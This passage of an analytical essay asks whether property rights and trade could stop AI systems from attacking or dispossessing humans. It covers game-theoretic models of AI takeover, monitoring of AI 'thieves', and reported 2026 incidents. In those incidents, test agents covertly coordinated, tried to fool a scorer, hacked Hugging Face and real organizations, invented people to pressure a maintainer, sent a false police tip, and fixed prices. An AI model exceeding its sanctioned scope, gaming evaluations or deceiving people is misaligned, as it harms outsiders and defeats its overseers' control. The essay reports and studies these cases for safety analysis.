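Current law draws this line, because it treats an AI system as its owner's property. Salib and Goldstein consider a system with roughly human abilities and goals that partly conflict with its owner's. A company whose system shares 40% of the company's goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so it will switch the first one off or retrain it. The system can pursue its goals only if it prevents this. Since the police and the government would back the company, the system has a reason to disable them too.

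Salib and Goldstein use illustrative numbers to model humans and AI systems as two players. Each can leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently.

| | Humans leave AI alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 3,000 each | AI 0, humans 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | AI 5,000, humans 0 | 1,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000. Threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't help, because it already expects destruction.

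Forbidding companies to delete their systems might help, but only within a narrow range. Humans would still make the AI work for them but would give up part of the 5,000. The AI must get more than 1,000, or it will fight. Humans must keep more than 3,000, or they will leave the AI alone, and it will then attack them. Any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 meets both conditions, but if a successful attack brings only 3,999, no transfer does. The AI would also doubt that its right not to be deleted would last, since humans could profit by taking it back.

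### How contracts change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose that humans and AI systems make small contracts with each other. A single contract not to attack wouldn't work, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. In a small contract, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Both sides can trade safely if the law lets the AI sue a customer who doesn't pay, own what it earns, and claim damages from anyone who harms it. Each trade brings each side 3, so after 1,667 trades both have more than the 5,000 they could get from a successful attack.

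This calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would in general only increase the number of trades needed, but if it is steep enough, no number of trades is enough. An endless series of trades worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1−δ), where δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next. This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994.

Frequent trade can solve the problem. For a party with a discount factor of 0.9 per year, 176 such trades a year would be enough. They would bring in 528 a year, a little over a tenth of the gain from attacking. An AI that could seize most of the world's land and factories would therefore need to gain a lot from trade with humans every year to have reason not to attack.

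Even then, peace is one equilibrium and mutual attack is another. Suppose future trade is worth 6,000 to each side. A side that trades gets 6,000 if the other trades and nothing if the other attacks. A side that attacks gets 5,000 if the other trades and 1,000 if the other attacks. Trading is the better choice only if the other side is at least 50% likely to trade. If future trade is worth 10,000, a 17% chance is enough, but if it is worth 5,001, the chance has to be 99.9%. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that both sides might attack out of distrust. They suggest granting rights early, while humans could still dominate the AI systems instead. Humans would be giving something up, which would show that they meant it.

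Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but in both cases each group had something to offer the other.

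The writer Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, makes a simpler case for giving AI systems legal freedoms. He argues that a system that can't own anything or refuse work has no lawful way to pursue goals its owner doesn't share, which leaves deception, theft or escape. Being able to earn and spend its own money would give it one. This seems right, but a system with both lawful and unlawful options will still compare what each would bring.

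### What humans would have to sell

Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could keep selling their labor even to AI systems that do every job better. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires a slower accountant who charges $300. An AI with valuable uses for its computing power might similarly pay humans to look after its servers.

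This works only if humans don't consume whatever the AI is shortest of. Humans can live without advanced chips, so an AI short of chips can gain by hiring humans. But humans need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to take the power supply and let humans starve.

They also set aside "high-power" systems, which could defeat humanity with almost no loss to themselves or have no use for human help. Granting these systems rights would make no difference, they write: "We are dead either way." They think a system would have to be extremely powerful to fit this description, because it would need to win before humans could wreck what it wanted, for example with a device that cripples the production of advanced chips.

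However, a weaker system could use its earnings to become that powerful. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. The duties would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence. AI systems would also have no right to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private. These limits could delay a system's growth in power while humans can still enforce them, but they would not protect humans from a system that had already evaded them.

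### When the balance of power is moving

In a separate paper, Goldstein himself argued that bargains between humans and AI systems would be unusually fragile. Neither side could easily judge its chances in a fight, because abilities would be hard to measure. Rapid gains in ability would create the commitment problem that Mohseni also describes. Humans and AI systems might also lack focal points for limiting a conflict. Human enemies have sometimes stopped at a river or refrained from using gas, but it is unclear what could serve as such a limit between a government and a program running in many data centers.

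Salib and Goldstein answer that trade avoids the commitment problem because it makes both sides richer, whereas a right not to be deleted only moves value from one side to the other. This answer is only partly convincing. Suppose trade is worth 6,000 to the AI and an attack today is worth 5,000 to either side, but both expect an attack by the AI to be worth 8,000 in ten years. The AI will attack when that time comes. If trade until then would bring humans only 2,000, they do better to attack now for 5,000, so the AI has a reason to strike first. Larger gains from trade make early war less likely, but humans may still lose everything later. The limits on self-improvement are a better answer, because they slow the shift in power.

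Shared law might supply some of the missing focal points. If humans and AI systems have used the same courts for years, both can recognize a breach. But as earlier cases showed, people can recognize a breach and still tolerate it when someone else is the victim.

### Owners who do no work

Guive Assadi's version, in *The case for AI property rights*, doesn't depend on AI systems wanting human labor. Humans might own land, shares and chip factories, though not the AI systems themselves, and live on the income. The systems would leave this property alone because taking it would make everyone's property less secure, which he thinks is also why other Americans leave Alaska's alone.

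He also gives a reason to think property doesn't depend on human instincts, which bears on Grace's distinction. Hunter-gatherers typically make a successful hunter share his kill, and groups have murdered hunters who refused. Secure private property came later, as a solution to problems of coordination that AI systems would also face. (Assadi works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies.)

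The podcast host Daniel Filan told Assadi that the Alaskans in the example have advantages humans would lack. Alaskans are much like other Americans, own guns, and would fight back. Conquering Alaska would also not let an American make copies of himself, whereas an AI could run copies of itself on computers it had seized.

Assadi replied by imagining a chain in which humans are the least capable, followed by A systems, then B systems, then C systems. If the stronger systems robbed the humans, the A systems would see that they might be next. Filan doubted this because the A systems would still do useful work, so the stronger systems could rob only those who do none. Assadi answered that newer systems would one day make the A systems useless too, and the A systems would still own their savings then. A rule that takes everything from useless owners would therefore be bad for any system that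 expects to become one.

This is the strongest part of Assadi's case, because the same expectation helps to protect pensioners. But adults know they will grow old, while an AI might expect its developers to keep upgrading it. Assadi asked why humans couldn't have upgrades too. Filan replied that engineers can inspect an AI, look up how they trained it, and design it to be easy to improve, whereas human brains evolved without any such plan. If he is right, AI systems could safely limit protection to those who can be upgraded, which would exclude humans.

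The most capable systems might also never expect to become useless. Filan imagined them doing 60% of all work and weaker systems doing 40%. Assadi thought that if the strong systems robbed humans, the weaker ones might go on strike or demand higher wages. Suppose human property would bring the strong systems 10 a year, and the weaker systems' work is worth 40 a year to the strong ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, the property is worth 100 in total, so a strike would have to last about three years to make the robbery unprofitable. The weaker systems would lose their wages during the strike. As in Weingast's game between a ruler and two groups, the strong systems could offer the weaker ones a share of the property to prevent it.

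Filan also suggested that the stronger systems could destroy the weaker ones and use their computers to run copies of themselves. Assadi replied that the weaker systems could wreck the computers first, and that simple jobs might always need small, cheap systems. Both are possible, but while they protect systems that do something useful, they don't give those systems a reason to defend humans.

Humans have rarely followed this reasoning. Filan said that if fear of precedent were enough, people would set a good example for future AI by no longer killing pigs. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about future AI, while every AI will know that newer ones are coming. But Filan's impression was that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, although they think about future AI constantly.

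### The other lines AI systems could draw

Assadi considers three rules that would leave humans out, and argues that AI systems are unlikely to settle on any of them.

Assadi concedes that his argument wouldn't apply to a single superintelligent system, which might keep everything for itself because it would have no other systems to worry about. Such a system could emerge if AI improved its own software at an accelerating pace. That depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research done so far doubles. Progress speeds up if this number is above one and slows down if it is below. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that the number for AI has recently been above one. But those gains came with ever more chips and data, whose supply couldn't grow much during a sudden burst of progress, so he puts the chance of such a burst at 5–10%. This is a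 personal guess, and he calls the estimates behind it extremely noisy.

Even if progress is slow, there might not be many independent systems. Salib and Goldstein think it plausible that the first system with human-level abilities would initially be the only important one. Millions of copies of it, all with the same goals, could act as a single decision-maker.

AI systems might instead protect only those that can coordinate at a superhuman level. Assadi replies that even perfectly rational parties fail to reach agreements when they have private information or can't bind themselves. AI systems couldn't solve this by showing each other their code, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. If two sides jointly built an AI to enforce a treaty, one of them might hide a back door in it. He also notes that Amazon is far better organized than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet doesn't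 rob him. But Amazon doesn't control the police, and the seller is a full legal person.

The third possibility is that AI systems protect the property of all AI systems and nobody else's. Assadi points out that most natural divisions between groups never lead to war. He thinks the division between AI systems and humans becomes dangerous mainly if humans deny AI systems rights, and compares the result to slave revolts that ended in massacres of free people. Giving AI systems rights may well remove that grievance, but the division would remain, and a group can lose its property without a war, as India's princes did.

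Assadi's argument therefore works best if many kinds of AI develop gradually and join mixed organizations with humans. He expects this partly because AI abilities are uneven. He wrote that at the start of 2026, systems that could solve mathematics olympiad problems still struggled to book a flight. Such gaps give humans and AI systems a reason to work together, but nobody knows how long the gaps will last.

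Assadi also thinks property rights would push companies to solve alignment, because a company would profit only from a system that willingly handed over its wages. Filan asked why anyone would then pay to build AI, and whether the proposal was secretly a way to pause AI development. Assadi said it would work as a pause only if alignment proved hard, and that the law could also give companies a share of their systems' earnings. Filan objected that a company able to align a system this well would hardly need property rights for safety. Assadi answered that values may drift over many generations of AI, so humans would eventually need the law.

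### What each version requires

| Version | What it requires of humans | What it requires of AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Savings, and one law shared with the machines | They keep that law among themselves and with humans |
| Grace | No clear line between humans and machines | Power is spread widely, and deserting the law together is hard |
| Salib and Goldstein | Labor worth buying, courts that enforce AI contracts, and some ability to do damage | They are patient, not overwhelmingly powerful, and short of something humans don't need |
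| Barnett | Willingness to let AI systems own things and refuse work | They can pursue their goals better by lawful means than by crime |
| Assadi | Property within a shared legal system, but no labor | They are numerous, develop gradually, can't coordinate perfectly, and expect to become obsolete |

Salib and Goldstein's version could work with a single AI if it gained enough from human labor. Assadi's could work after human labor had lost its value, but it needs many AI systems that are wary of each other. The two versions could protect humans first through trade and later through fear of precedent. This would require many independent AI systems to exist by the time humans had nothing left to sell, and to see human property as protected by the same rule as their own.

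## How AI agents have treated rules and property so far

No AI system today owns savings that a court would protect, so nobody can observe whether such a system would defend property it shared with humans. But companies run AI agents, language models that use computers to carry out long tasks on their own, and in 2026 some of these agents broke into other people's computers. Most of the break-ins companies have described in detail happened during tests of hacking ability, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. They are evidence of what agents can do when other people's property is in the way of their goal, but not of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

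### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On July 7, 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other.

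Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had turned a shared software store into a message board. Two of the three work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third works at the safety organization Redwood Research. Between July 8 and July 13, the agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

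The agents were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored. Within hours, they had worked out how to compute the hidden codes, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI used no such scorer, so they could have passed by handing in the codes. Instead, hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool the imagined scorer, and the attack grew out of this search. The investigators used software to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By its classification, 97 sought access to the scorer or information about it, 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 had a broader interest in credentials or infrastructure.

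Many agents recognized that the attack went beyond their task. One decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. The investigators describe only one agent that refused to take part at all. Another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third, which had apparently found the first way into Hugging Face's servers, vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. The agent that had suggested the email dropped the idea.

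### Ownership among the agents

The agents were more careful with each other's work. They labeled files and jobs with an "owner", and an agent could post a "hold" or a "veto" to stop others from interfering. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to upload it, because only the owner was supposed to write there. The teammate looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

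These rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, and another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a hold. An "owner" here was also little more than whoever was in charge of something for a few days. Still, an owner on the message board could often keep other agents away from a file, while Hugging Face's ownership of its servers stopped almost none of them. California's miners similarly respected each other's claims but drove other people off the land.

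Some agents also ran experiments that would probably ruin their own results, so that others could learn from the outcome. One had promised to do this and then tried to put it off. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, and it apparently went ahead, citing fairness. An agent's run normally ends when it submits its answer, so it had no future dealings to protect, and the theory of repeated games would predict that it would break its promise. The sacrifice may have been small, since this agent and several others thought they had already failed, but self-interest still explains this cooperation poorly.

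Training is a more likely explanation. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same unreleased research model. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. OpenAI reports that agents first left notes for each other during training in May, and that the agents behind the July message board had trained while that earlier channel existed. The 700 attackers were therefore not 700 independent parties who each decided to join.

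Katja Grace argues that robbery by a large group is hard to organize, partly because someone might report it. In this case the organizers recruited openly. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting humans, but none that did. Some saw no easy way to reach a person and didn't look for one. Agents might behave differently if they had a reporting channel and a reason to use it. But among these near-identical agents, which had neither, the fear of being reported did not protect Hugging Face.

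Wijk and colleagues had six days to study a large amount of material, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also powered about 5% of the attackers. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. The number of participants is fairly reliable because it comes from message logs, but the classification of motives is less certain.

### The British and Anthropic tests

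The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar problem that month on a smaller scale. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

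AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without exceeding its limits. But some agents exceeded their limits even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI isn't certain when the agents understood that their targets were real. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic later reviewed the case and found that Mythos 5 was very hard to turn away from the attack, even when told that it was dealing with real people. A mistaken belief that everything was simulated therefore seems unlikely to fully explain what the agents did.

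That belief mattered more in Anthropic's own tests. After the Hugging Face attack, the company searched 141,006 earlier test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, models broke into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

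The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognized that its target was real in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, and its malicious software ran on 15 real systems. A newer internal model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

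If newer models do stop more often, training is probably the reason. They would resemble the officials in Hurwicz's lecture who obey the rules out of conviction, and such obedience can work even when the rules are not self-enforcing. Humans would then be relying on the models' values, which Hanson hoped would not be necessary.

### How to read the rates

The proportion of agents that misbehaved depends heavily on which agents one counts.

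| Agents or runs counted | Number | How many took unauthorized action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: all agents in the July test | tens of thousands | about 700 in the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI: agents active on the message board as the attack spread | 533 | over 90% |
| AISI: all runs | 122 | 10 |
| AISI: Mythos 5 only | 43 | 9 |
| Anthropic: all runs reviewed | 141,006 | 6 |

Anthropic's figure works out to about one run in 23,500, but most of those agents may never have come across a real target. By contrast, the figure of over 90% covers agents that had already found an unauthorized channel, often because their task was impossible, and could see hundreds of others joining in. Neither figure is an estimate of how an agent will behave on an ordinary task, such as booking a hotel for an office worker.

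Agents have also crossed boundaries during ordinary tasks. In May, OpenAI was training an agent to fill in a spreadsheet and had blocked its access to the files it needed. The agent tried to break through the block. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, was making up and carrying out sample tasks on random web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Neither case involved a customer or a hacking test.

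The full number of incidents is unknown. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations that its agents might have affected them, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the top AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Some of these may turn out to be harmless, so the figure is not a count of break-ins.

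### Experiments with artificial societies

Researchers have also put language models into small simulated societies to see what rules emerge. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a review, describes an early example inspired by Hobbes. The agents began in anarchy, each looking after itself, and eventually agreed to let an authority enforce order, after which their society became stable and prosperous. The agents may have been reproducing Hobbes's argument, which appears often in the human writing the models learned from, so the experiment may not show that law can arise without a state.

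Some of these studies aim only to imitate people. *Law in Silico* (2025) gave agents the profiles of individual people and simulated how often they would commit theft, assault and other crimes. The simulated crime rates largely matched real ones. This is useful for studying human laws, but a model's behavior when playing a poor young man is little evidence of what it would do when not playing a role.

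Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) randomly paired AI agents within groups of 24 to 200 and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. The groups settled on a shared name although no agent could see the whole group, and a committed minority could sometimes switch everyone to another. AI agents can evidently create focal points among themselves, and these can shift.

Punishment has worked less well. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents decided how much to contribute to a common fund and could pay to punish those who contributed little. Some older-style models kept cooperation high, but models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, often did worse because they tended to keep their money and let others contribute. This suggests that more calculating systems may not give up their own resources to protect others, though o1 is far behind current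 models.

In an earlier study from 2024, groups of five agents shared a simulated fishing lake, a pasture or a river that their factories polluted. Most models ruined the resource, and even the best model sustained it in fewer than 54% of all runs across the three settings.

Results of this kind also depend on the rules the experimenter chooses. In *Artificial Institutions* (2026), four artificial buyers and four artificial sellers traded under different exchange rules, and each could trade one unit per period. When they bargained in pairs, prices came close to the competitive level, but many trades that would have benefited both sides never happened. The study concludes that researchers shouldn't attribute such outcomes to the model alone.

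Instructions also affect how agents behave. In 2026, the testing company Andon Labs ran a simulated vending business in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund it never paid and fixed prices with its competitors. Being able to hold money in the simulation did not make it keep its promise, but it had little reason to expect a penalty for breaking it.

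### Agents with nothing to lose

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no property and no legal standing. If the attack made everyone's data a little less safe, they lost nothing, and they had no reason to fear being robbed themselves. Their behavior therefore doesn't test Assadi's claim that AI systems that own property would defend human property to protect their own, or the related claim that ownership would change what AI systems have reason to do. Someone who accepts either claim could even expect agents without property to behave this way.

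The simulated societies come closer, because their agents can sometimes own things. But the agents lose nothing lasting when a simulation ends, and most of these experiments are short. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) notes that existing simulations have focused mainly on short-term coordination or exchange between two parties. A closer test would give agents accounts they kept from one task to the next and could lose if property became insecure. It would then let some agents rob an owner who had nothing to offer the others, and record whether the others paid to stop the robbery.

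## Whether the law would still protect people who contribute little

Until someone runs such an experiment, we have to rely on theory to judge how AI systems would treat an owner with nothing to offer them. Mohseni's model is the most precise so far, and its results are discouraging. In this model, an AI that no longer needs humans leaves them as well off as they were before AI only if it would lose a lot by fighting them or if it cares about them.

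### What an AI gives up by sparing humans

In the model, humans and AI systems divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. Mohseni mostly treats all the AI systems as a single party. Before AI, humans had the whole unit. AI makes resources more productive in human hands, so humans can live as well as before on less. If resources become ten times as productive, humans need only 0.1 of the unit.

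Human welfare in the model is 1 − e<sup>−sx</sup>, where x is the human share and s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, both were 1, so welfare was 0.63. If s rises to 10, humans need a share of only 0.1 for the same welfare.

Suppose the AI doesn't care about humans at all. What it will leave them then depends on two things. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of its output that it could still produce without human help. The cost of conflict, γ, is the fraction of its output that it would lose if its dealings with humans broke down, for example because they sabotaged its power supply. If x<sub>h</sub> is the share humans need to be as well off as before, the AI will accept leaving them that much only if

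$$x_h < (1-\theta) + \gamma.$$

The right side adds up humans' two kinds of leverage. An AI with an independence of 0.8 loses a fifth of its output without humans, so it could gain by leaving them a share of 0.1 even if they can do no damage. But an AI in a strong bargaining position may leave humans only enough to keep them working. If a share of 0.05 is enough for that, and humans would do even worse by refusing, their welfare falls to 0.39.

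For a fully independent AI, θ is 1, so only the losses from conflict deter it. It leaves humans their 0.1 only if it would lose more than a tenth of its output in a conflict. Sabotage may stop being enough of a deterrent as output grows, since damage worth 2 is 20% of an output of 10 but only 2% of an output of 100.

Humans without leverage have to rely on alignment. Mohseni measures this as a weight α between 0 and 1 that the AI puts on human welfare, with the rest of the weight on its own goal. If the AI's capability κ is what it can produce per unit of resources, sparing humans costs it κx<sub>h</sub>. A fully independent AI finds this worthwhile only if

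$$\alpha \ge \frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h + 0.63}.$$

With x<sub>h</sub> at 0.1, the required alignment is at least 0.61 at a capability of 10 and at least 0.94 at a capability of 100. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the requirements rise to 0.73 and 0.96. Mohseni notes that such numbers depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs, so the trend matters more than the exact values. The more an AI could do with the resources humans need, the more it has to care about humans to leave them alone.

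### Fear of precedent as a cost of conflict

Assadi's argument about AI property rights fits this model. If robbing humans would make all property less secure, AI systems would lose from a conflict with humans even if the humans did them no harm. In that case, he and Mohseni disagree mainly about how large this loss would be.

Suppose robbing humans might start a wave of robberies among AI systems that would destroy 60% of their output. If humans hold a tenth of all resources, AI systems that put the chance of such a wave above 1 in 6 would leave them alone. This uncertainty protects small holdings better than large ones, as it did in the earlier example of the ten powerful owners.

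Mohseni assumes that the cost of conflict shrinks relative to AI output as AI becomes more capable. This is plausible for sabotage, but less so for insecure property, because a richer AI economy has more to lose when property is insecure. The cost could stay at the same fraction of output indefinitely. Mohseni's condition allows for this, and the paper grants that institutions can protect a weak party as long as the cost of breaking them stays large enough.

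Whether the law would still protect people who contribute little depends on whether AI systems draw the line that worried Grace, between humans and themselves. If every AI system can see that only humans are being robbed, the chance that this sets off a wave of robberies may be close to zero, however rich the AI economy is. The essay *On Owning Galaxies* predicts that AI systems will draw this line. They might recognize each other's property under agreements that humans aren't party to, and give human contracts as little attention as people give to the trees that dogs have marked. The essay gives little argument that AI systems would choose this line over others, but in past expropriations people often chose a similar one.

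### Who would enforce the law

Mohseni accepts that laws would protect humans if they remained binding after humans had lost their leverage. But someone would have to enforce those laws, so the protection would still depend on alignment. If another AI enforced them, the protection would depend partly on whether that AI cared about humans. If the law worked through a constraint inside each AI, that constraint would itself be a form of alignment.

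A third possibility is that many AI systems that don't care about humans enforce the law because they are wary of each other. Each would punish a system that robbed humans, because a system that got away with it might rob other AI systems next.

Mohseni's results on competing AI variants indicate how effective punishment would have to be. Suppose law-abiding systems leave humans a tenth of the resources, while thieves take that tenth too and use it to multiply. If monitors catch half of the thieves and take 30% of what each caught thief has, thieves lose 15% on average, which is more than they gain by stealing. If thieves get better at hiding and monitors catch only 30% of them, the average loss falls to 9% and thieves spread.

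Monitoring also gets weaker if the monitors belong to the same population as the thieves, since a thief won't report other thieves. In the first example, thieves take over once they make up more than a third of all systems. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population they watch.

This arithmetic is the same whether the monitors care about humans or only fear thieves, so fear could be enough to protect humans. But the monitors would have to keep believing that a system that robs humans is a threat to the monitors too, and they could all stop believing it at once.

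Distance would make enforcement even harder. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if someone conquered an occupied galaxy, neighboring galaxies might not find out for millions of years. It considers superintelligent surveillance as a way to prevent such attacks. Whoever designed the surveillance system would decide whose property it protected.

### Losing property without a crime

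Fear of setting a precedent might stop theft, but humans could still lose most of what they own without anyone breaking the law. The samurai and the Indian princes lost their incomes this way, and other owners had little reason to be alarmed.

Suppose a government taxes all wealth at 2% a year, whether humans or AIs own it, and spends the money on power plants for data centers. AIs that own wealth get much of the tax back as cheaper electricity, while humans get very little. After fifty years, the tax has taken about 64% of what a human family's savings would otherwise have been worth. No AI owner would see this tax as a robbery that might spread. *Superintelligence and Law* predicts that AI agents will help shape the law, including the rules that govern them, so humans might have less and less say in such choices.

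*On Owning Galaxies* warns that an AI far more intelligent than people could also get them to sign away their property in valid contracts. Courts can already cancel a contract if someone was defrauded into signing it or was unable to understand it, and people could hire AI advisers to check the terms. But if only another AI can spot the trick, people need one that works faithfully for them.

People who contribute little could lose out in fair auctions too. Suppose a family lives on $60,000 a year from its investments and spends $6,000 of it on energy. If AI companies bid up the price of energy twentyfold, the same energy costs $120,000. The family can still pay if its income has also risen twentyfold, so its safety depends on whether its investments keep up with the AI economy.

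The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks they probably would not. He argues that the most valuable capital may take new forms, such as ownership of AI minds, just as factories became more valuable than the land that aristocrats owned. Buying a share of everything would be difficult, because index funds hold established companies, while much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new ones, some of which need little outside money. Shareholders also know less about a company than its managers do, and this disadvantage would grow if the managers were AI systems.

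Millidge also points out that small losses compound. If 1% of human-owned wealth passes to AI systems in each round of growth, humans own 37% of the total after a hundred rounds. If half passes each time, humans own 0.1% after ten rounds.

A falling share doesn't have to make anyone poorer. If the economy grows by 10% in each of those hundred rounds, it becomes almost 14,000 times larger, and humans with 37% of it are about 5,000 times richer than when they started. Millidge himself thinks people would probably live much better than they do now for a long time. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a similar outcome, in which AI respects human property and the human and AI economies grow side by side, but the human one gradually becomes a negligible part of the whole.

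People with a negligible share of the economy may struggle to keep control of the government that protects that share. In 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and his co-authors called this process gradual disempowerment. States, markets and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human labor and thought, so they may stop once AI can supply both. This could happen without any AI seizing power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that it could begin while humans still work alongside AI assistants, if these teams outcompete people working alone but their output no longer reflects human values.

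Oil states suggest how governments might behave. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments living on taxes from AI would lose their incentive to look after citizens, so they should introduce a tax on AI use before that happens. The paper overstates its case by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Qatar shows that a government can treat citizens generously without needing their work, though those citizens depend on their rulers choosing to share the money.

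Humans might also resist. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes running AI agents through a special kind of corporation, replies that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption, and notes that in one of them nobody challenges the AI systems that run society. The objection is fair, because voters who saw themselves losing power would have reason to act. But if they lost it slowly, there would be no single event, such as a canceled election, to unite them in protest. Votes also protect people only if officials and soldiers, or the machines that replace them, respect the result.

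### The case for capital owners

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell worries less that human owners will lose their capital than that a few of them will end up with nearly all of it. Today a third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands, so when people accumulate capital, its returns fall and wages rise, which has tended to limit inequality. Once machines can do all the work, extra machines stay useful without extra workers, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns them.

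Trammell and Patel expect the richest and most patient savers to pull further ahead, because they reinvest more and can buy into private companies closed to small investors. Scott Alexander describes a simpler version of the argument on Astral Codex Ten. In that version, everyone would get about equally good AI investment advice and earn the same return, so each person's share of total wealth would stay roughly where it was when AI took over.

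Even perfectly secure property would do little for people who own almost nothing. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public stock held by households, and the poorest half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Trammell and Patel therefore recommend high, progressive taxes on capital.

Investors could easily escape such taxes in a fast-growing economy. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax. If her capital earns 5% a year and she puts all new investment in the other country, she needs about a decade to have twice as much there. If it earns 100% a year, she needs one year. Trammell and Patel conclude that countries would have to coordinate their taxes, and they expect coordination to become harder.

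Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, finds it odd that Trammell and Patel's essay assumes property will stay secure while calling for heavy taxes on wealth. Humans in general face this difficulty, because people who own little need governments to take some of the property that the rich need governments to protect. Trammell and Patel hope that governments could redistribute income from capital without threatening other rights, because people regard inherited wealth as less deserved than wages, but AIs that own property might not make that distinction.

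The same split appears in Mohseni's model when a small elite controls something the AI needs, such as chips. In one example, an elite of 5% of the population stays as well off as before AI, even with no alignment, until the AI's independence passes 0.92. For everyone else to stay as well off, the AI needs an alignment of 0.81 even when its independence is 0.5. The gap arises because the model assumes that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict, which seems realistic.

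Trammell and Patel think ordinary people could keep some political power even after their work lost its value, because power can also come from being able to destroy things. They write that AI may spread that ability widely, for example by making it easier to engineer a virus. One of the researchers behind the gradual disempowerment paper replied that a virus endangers humans much more than it endangers a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have a reason to reduce the number of humans or confine them. This reply is convincing for biological weapons, but humans might find better ways to threaten data centers.

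In a comment on *On Owning Galaxies*, Alexander gave a less violent reason to expect property to survive. AI companies might succeed in training their systems to follow written instructions that include obeying national law. The future economy would then grow out of the present one, and money could keep its value. In that case, property would survive because the companies had solved a version of the alignment problem, whether or not the law was self-enforcing.

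### Whether humans would be cheap to keep

A vast economy could support every human in comfort with a tiny fraction of its resources. The table applies Mohseni's formula to a fully independent AI to show how much difference this makes. In the middle column, human-held resources become ten times as productive and then stop improving. In the right column, their productivity keeps rising in step with the AI's capability.

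| AI capability | Least alignment needed if humans always need a share of 0.1 | Least alignment needed if the share humans need falls as capability rises |
|---|---|---|
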